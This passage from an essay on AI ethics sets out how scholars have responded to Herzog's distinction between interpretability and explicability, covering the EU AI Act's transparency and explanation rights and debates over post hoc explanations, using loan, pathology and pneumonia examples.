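But the reason supports a belief about the patient's risk. Whether they should take a daily drug to reduce that risk depends on how they feel about side effects, which the model leaves out. A designer could add this by asking the patient to set B and C in the formula above. The model would then show a risk of 27% and the patient's own threshold of 20%, so the patient could see why treatment suited them. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that a questionnaire could capture everything a patient cares about, and it would miss something like a granddaughter's birth. So an interpretable model can justify a decision when the patient's priorities are simple enough to write down. In other cases, it provides some of the reasons, and the rest have to come from the conversation.

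### Better tools and ethical reflection

Three years after the Comment called for white-box tools, Herzog and Blank's *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap* (2024) criticised attempts to turn ethical principles into clear rules that developers can simply follow, or to hand the work to ethics experts. They think such attempts are likely to turn ethics into another form of technical implementation, and they object especially when the aim is to speed up adoption or create trust. They want developers and people with relevant knowledge to reflect together on what a principle means in a particular setting.

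The two positions are mostly compatible. Herzog and Blank accept that this reflection needs support and propose shared platforms to organise it. A tool for Bayesian networks could support it too. If the screen showed the hospital's 35% threshold, staff and patients would have a specific figure to discuss, though the software couldn't determine what the threshold should be.

The two publications differ somewhat over motives. The tools called for in the Comment would help sell white-box models, and Herzog and Blank criticise a similar concern with adoption. A hospital could buy such a tool, record that its system was now explicable, and never discuss the threshold. To meet the demands of both publications, it would have to give someone the job of explaining the threshold and the power to change it.

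### What the EU AI Act requires

European law partly addresses the demand for justification and accountability. Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Freyer and colleagues (2024) take the Act to require that medical decision-support systems be explainable by design or use post hoc methods. But Article 13 doesn't specify a method or level of explanation, so a supplier might try to satisfy it with a feature-attribution chart.

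Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This is close to Buijsman's idea of explaining the decision instead of the model. The article also makes clear who has to respond, but it doesn't require the organisation to show that its reasons were good.

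The right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I. Someone refused a loan may therefore have a right to an explanation that many patients lack.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the AI Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a bank that received a request for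 an explanation in late 2026 could argue that its credit-scoring system was not yet legally high-risk.

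## How have other scholars responded?

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Herzog's Comment, *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability*. The clearest sign of its reception is that *Interpretierbarkeit und Erklärbarkeit*, a web page from the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), recommends it as further reading. The page's title means "interpretability and explainability", a slightly different pair of terms from Herzog's "interpretability" and "explicability".

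*Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, the 2026 review that found the same loose vocabulary in medicine, does not cite Herzog. The reviewers remark that papers on AI in emergency care mention accountability surprisingly rarely. One possible reason is that people think of explicability as only a matter of understanding the model.

Herzog's longer article on medical AI has had more of a response.

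### Explanations as part of scientific work

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Practice*, Ratti (2022) accepts Herzog's idea that explicable AI can be an interface between a system and its users, and extends it from medicine to science in general. Ratti borrows a distinction between a tool's effect and its purpose. An electric screwdriver's effect is to turn screws, but someone's purpose in using it might be to hang pictures. A tool can have the right effect and still fail to achieve its purpose.

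Ratti's main example is LYNA, a Google program that analyses slides of lymph-node tissue to detect whether cancer has spread there. Its effect is a label, "metastatic" or "not metastatic", while its purpose is to help a pathologist reach a diagnosis, which also depends on an interview, a physical examination and other tests. The label alone is hard to combine with the other evidence. If the program also highlights the parts of the slide that most influenced the label, the pathologist can look there and may recognise a type of cell common in breast cancer. That would help rule out some diagnoses and make others more likely.

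The example is persuasive because the pathologist can see the cells. Even if the highlighting misrepresented how the program reached its answer, the cells on the slide would still be evidence. A bar chart of a patient's age and oxygen level doesn't offer such an independent check.

But LYNA is a black box with a post hoc explanation, the combination Herzog worries about in the Comment. Ratti also says that such explanations make AI tools "more interpretable", though in the stricter usage they do not. Ratti was responding to the medical article, so this isn't an objection to the Comment, but it shows that even a sympathetic reader of Herzog can conflate the two ideas.

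### Can post hoc explanations have ethical value?

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that they can't. He lists four values that explanations might serve (autonomy, control, safety and trust) and cites Herzog's medical article for trust. This is a narrow use of the article, since Herzog argues there that explicable systems strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness.

Robbins divides AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them. A person can look at a photograph that a program has labeled a cat, and a doctor can biopsy a mole that it has labeled cancerous. Game moves are also verifiable, because the result eventually shows whether they were good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked strange or even bad to human observers but turned out to be brilliant.

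Other outputs are non-verifiable. A company might use a program to pick the best candidate for a job, but even if that person does well, someone the company rejected might have done better. Robbins calls such outputs "ideals". He also counts generative AI's outputs as non-verifiable because, although people can check the facts in a text, the text as a whole is neither correct nor incorrect.

Robbins thinks an explanation adds nothing of ethical value when the output is verifiable. A doctor who can take a biopsy already has control over the diagnosis and doesn't need to know which edge of the mole the program relied on. Researchers might want to know, because an unexpected feature could suggest a new hypothesis about skin cancer. Robbins accepts that explanations have this epistemic value, and even an inaccurate one could be useful, since the researchers would test the hypothesis anyway.

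The trouble with the mole example is that doctors take biopsies when the result is positive. Suppose the program had the same error rates as the first test in the earlier diagnostic example. Out of 20,000 people, 1,340 would get a positive result, and biopsies could check them all. The other 18,660 would get a negative result, and 40 of them would have cancer. Doctors would not take 18,660 biopsies to find those 40, so an output can be verifiable in principle but go unverified in practice. A doctor who learned that the program had relied on the lighting in the photograph might order a biopsy despite a negative result.

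A loan refusal is a harder case for explanations. If a bank grants a loan, it eventually finds out whether the customer repays it, but if it refuses, it never learns what would have happened. Robbins accepts that a bank officer who sees only the word "refuse" has no basis for endorsing or rejecting the decision. An officer with a SHAP chart could overrule a refusal that depended on the applicant's race, but the bank would probably not give the model anyone's race. The model might instead learn to use a proxy, such as an address or a name, or some combination of inputs that nobody recognises as a proxy, and the officer could then find nothing wrong in the chart.

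Robbins also doubts that anyone can tell whether the chart is accurate. He compares an explanation to a translation from German, which people can't judge if they don't know what the German words mean. The patterns in a neural network are too complex for people to put into words, so people have nothing to check the explanation against. He cites a study in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified examples. SHAP explanations confused them, and they did no better than people without explanations.

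The comparison with translation is too pessimistic, because the bank can experiment on the model. If the chart suggests that the applicant's postcode led to the refusal, the bank can rerun the application with a different postcode. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, changing them one at a time takes 30 extra runs, but trying every combination takes more than a billion, so the bank could easily miss an unfair combination. Robbins is right that an officer can't use the chart to rule out discrimination, but it may still reveal some. If the bank then reverses an unfair refusal, the applicant has gained something of ethical value.

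He advises against using black-box models "whenever interpretability is a requirement", which agrees with Herzog's preference for white boxes in the Comment. Robbins says that a realistic decision tree for loans would need many rules, but that anyone could still explain an output by tracing its route through the tree. Herzog's concern applies here, because an applicant facing two hundred rules would need help to understand that route.

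Robbins limits his criticism to post hoc explanations of black boxes, so it doesn't apply to the tools Herzog wants. Robbins's worry about translation would also be less serious for those tools, since people could compare the explanation with the tool's rules.

### A principle for AI or for decisions?

Critics were attacking the principle of explicability before Herzog relied on it. Herzog's distinction between interpretability and explicability could hold even if the principle fails. To undermine the distinction, a critic would have to show that if people can follow a model from its structure, its users will understand it and someone will be accountable for it, and none of the critics argues this.

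Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, holds that the purpose of explicability is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. A person has this control if they know enough about the reasons for an algorithm's decision to accept, challenge or overrule it. Robbins has three objections to making explicability a principle for AI.

Robbins thinks the need for an explanation should depend on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, he thinks a bank should explain a refusal whether a person or a program made it. Floridi and colleagues had already limited their recommendation to "socially significant" decisions, but Robbins replies that once they specify which decisions need explaining, the principle no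 longer has anything to do with AI. This would change the principle's scope, but Herzog could easily accept it, since explicability in his sense already concerns how people use a system.

His second objection is that the principle would prevent harmless and beneficial uses of AI. His example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he concedes that operators might come to assume that nothing is wrong unless the program raises an alarm. This concern seems serious, since the recruiters in Buijsman's example did worse with a more accurate system. But explanations might not solve the problem, so the objection still has some force against a principle that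 covers all AI.

Robbins's third objection is the "catch" in his paper's title. An explanation of a refusal is useful only if the loan officer knows which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank already knows this, he argues, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

This doesn't follow, because a bank can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. It could allow income, debts and payment history, exclude everything else, and let a program like CORELS work out the cut-offs from past loans. The result would be a machine-learned model that the staff could read. Robbins offers a choice between rules written by hand and models nobody can follow, which leaves out the white-box models that learn from data, the kind Herzog wants people to use.

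Kawamleh's *Against explainability requirements for ethical artificial intelligence in health care* (2023), which DRZE also lists, opposes such requirements in medicine, judging by its title. Dropping them would weaken the principle of explicability in the field where Herzog has defended it most fully. But interpretability and explicability would still be different things, and only part of the principle would be affected. A hospital that no longer had to explain its system's outputs could still be required to name someone responsible for them.

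### Do the other four principles already cover it?

Cortese and colleagues asked in 2022 whether explainability should be a fifth principle of AI ethics. They think a principle should state a final aim, whereas explicability always serves other principles. They therefore consider it an "epistemic requirement", something people need to know to satisfy the other four. Jonathan Adams discusses their answer in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*.

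Ursin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radiology. They argue that doctors have to explain AI results to prevent harm and obtain informed consent, and that justice requires giving patients a way to appeal. By contrast, Loi and colleagues would replace explicability with the three principles of control, transparency and accountability. Their proposal would suit Herzog's argument quite well, because listing transparency and accountability separately would make it hard for an organisation to mistake a transparent model for an accountable one.

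Adams defends the single fifth principle, using the example of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model has learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the asthmatic patients in its data received especially aggressive treatment in intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients without asthma die, and that 20% of those with asthma would die under ordinary treatment but 5% die in intensive care. From these data, the model predicts that asthma halves the risk. If the hospital then sends asthmatic patients home, their risk could be 20% or more.

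A doctor would probably notice this mistake, but an opaque model might contain others that nobody has thought of. Adams thinks it would be irresponsible to use the model knowing this, apart from any foreseeable harm.

In reply to Cortese and colleagues, Adams says that a principle doesn't have to state one of the most general aims of ethics. In early versions of the four-principle approach, the principles stood midway between moral theories and practical rules, and people with different theories could agree on them. Adams thinks explicability is a principle of this kind, because under any plausible theory, professionals must understand their tools before anyone can hold them responsible for the results. Adams compares it with the "mutuality principle", an earlier proposal that doctors should look for ways to avoid conflicts between the other four principles. The mutuality principle is about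 those four, and its proponent argued that nobody could derive it from them.

This shows that explicability could be a principle, but it's less clear that ethics needs it to be one. Supporters of every moral theory would also accept the rule "Check your equipment before you use it", and following it would help doctors to satisfy the other four principles, but hardly anyone would call it a fifth principle.

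Adams also considers the objection that doctors often can't explain their own judgements, so much of ordinary medicine would violate a principle of explicability. Adams replies that other people can often find the reasons in a doctor's training and the norms of the profession. This reply is less convincing in the pneumonia case, because the source of the model's error also lay outside the model, in how a hospital treated asthmatic patients. But a doctor's training usually includes the reason for sending those patients to intensive care, while the model's data recorded only that they survived.

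The Comment would lose little if Cortese and colleagues were right. Meeting an "epistemic requirement" would still take more than a readable model, and Herzog could call for the same tools under that name. The dispute matters more for Herzog's claim that shutting people out of medical knowledge is wrong in itself, and not only because it leads to worse health. But Herzog could describe the exclusion as an injustice or a failure to respect patients' autonomy, and justice and autonomy are both among the original four principles.

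### Who should get the explanation?

In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which applies unless something more important overrides it. For example, an accurate diagnosis might justify using an opaque model, and an emergency might leave no time for explanations. Cheon answers much of Robbins's second objection by limiting the duty to morally significant uses of AI, so a Go program's moves need no explanation.

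Cheon also suggests that explicability could conflict with fairness, because a simple model may rely on proxies for race or gender. But complex models can do this too, as Robbins's loan example shows, and their proxies are harder to find.

The "dual nature" in the title refers to two purposes of explanation. People who make decisions with an algorithm need explanations to judge for themselves whether to follow it, while people subject to those decisions need them so that their trust is warranted. Cheon criticises Robbins for recognising only the decision-maker's needs.

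Their disagreement is clearest in the case of a loan. Robbins says in the 2019 article that an applicant who is told their debts are too high for their income usually can't judge whether this justifies a refusal, while a bank officer can. Cheon replies that an applicant may need an explanation even if it isn't enough for them to judge the decision. Suppose the bank says that debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income. The applicant may not know whether that is too much, but they may know that they paid off a car loan last month and that the true figure is 30%. The officer wouldn't learn this from studying the algorithm. Robbins mentions in a footnote that people may need explanations to contest mistakes, but he regards this as a separate goal from human control.

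Ratti's response to Herzog raises a difficulty for Cheon's appeal to trust. Ratti says that trust belongs between people because someone who breaks it deserves blame, and a machine can't deserve blame. Cheon agrees that a program can't care about the interests of the people who rely on it. In Cheon's view, they trust the whole arrangement, including the developers, the bank and the bodies that set standards. Trust in this sense is close to the accountability half of explicability.

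Cheon then argues that this arrangement can't be trustworthy if the algorithm is opaque, because nobody can tell whether its decisions are fair. That claim is too strong, since a regulator could look for unfair patterns across all applicants, as Babic and colleagues propose for patients. But such a check wouldn't uncover the wrong debt figure in one applicant's file.

Cheon suspects that a bank officer needs an explanation of how a model works, while an applicant needs an explanation of why it produced a particular result. If so, Herzog's distinction becomes more useful, because the same readable model might be explicable to the officer but not to the applicant. For a Bayesian network, the bank could show the officer the arrows and probabilities, and send the applicant a letter listing the figures it used and the change that would have reversed the decision.
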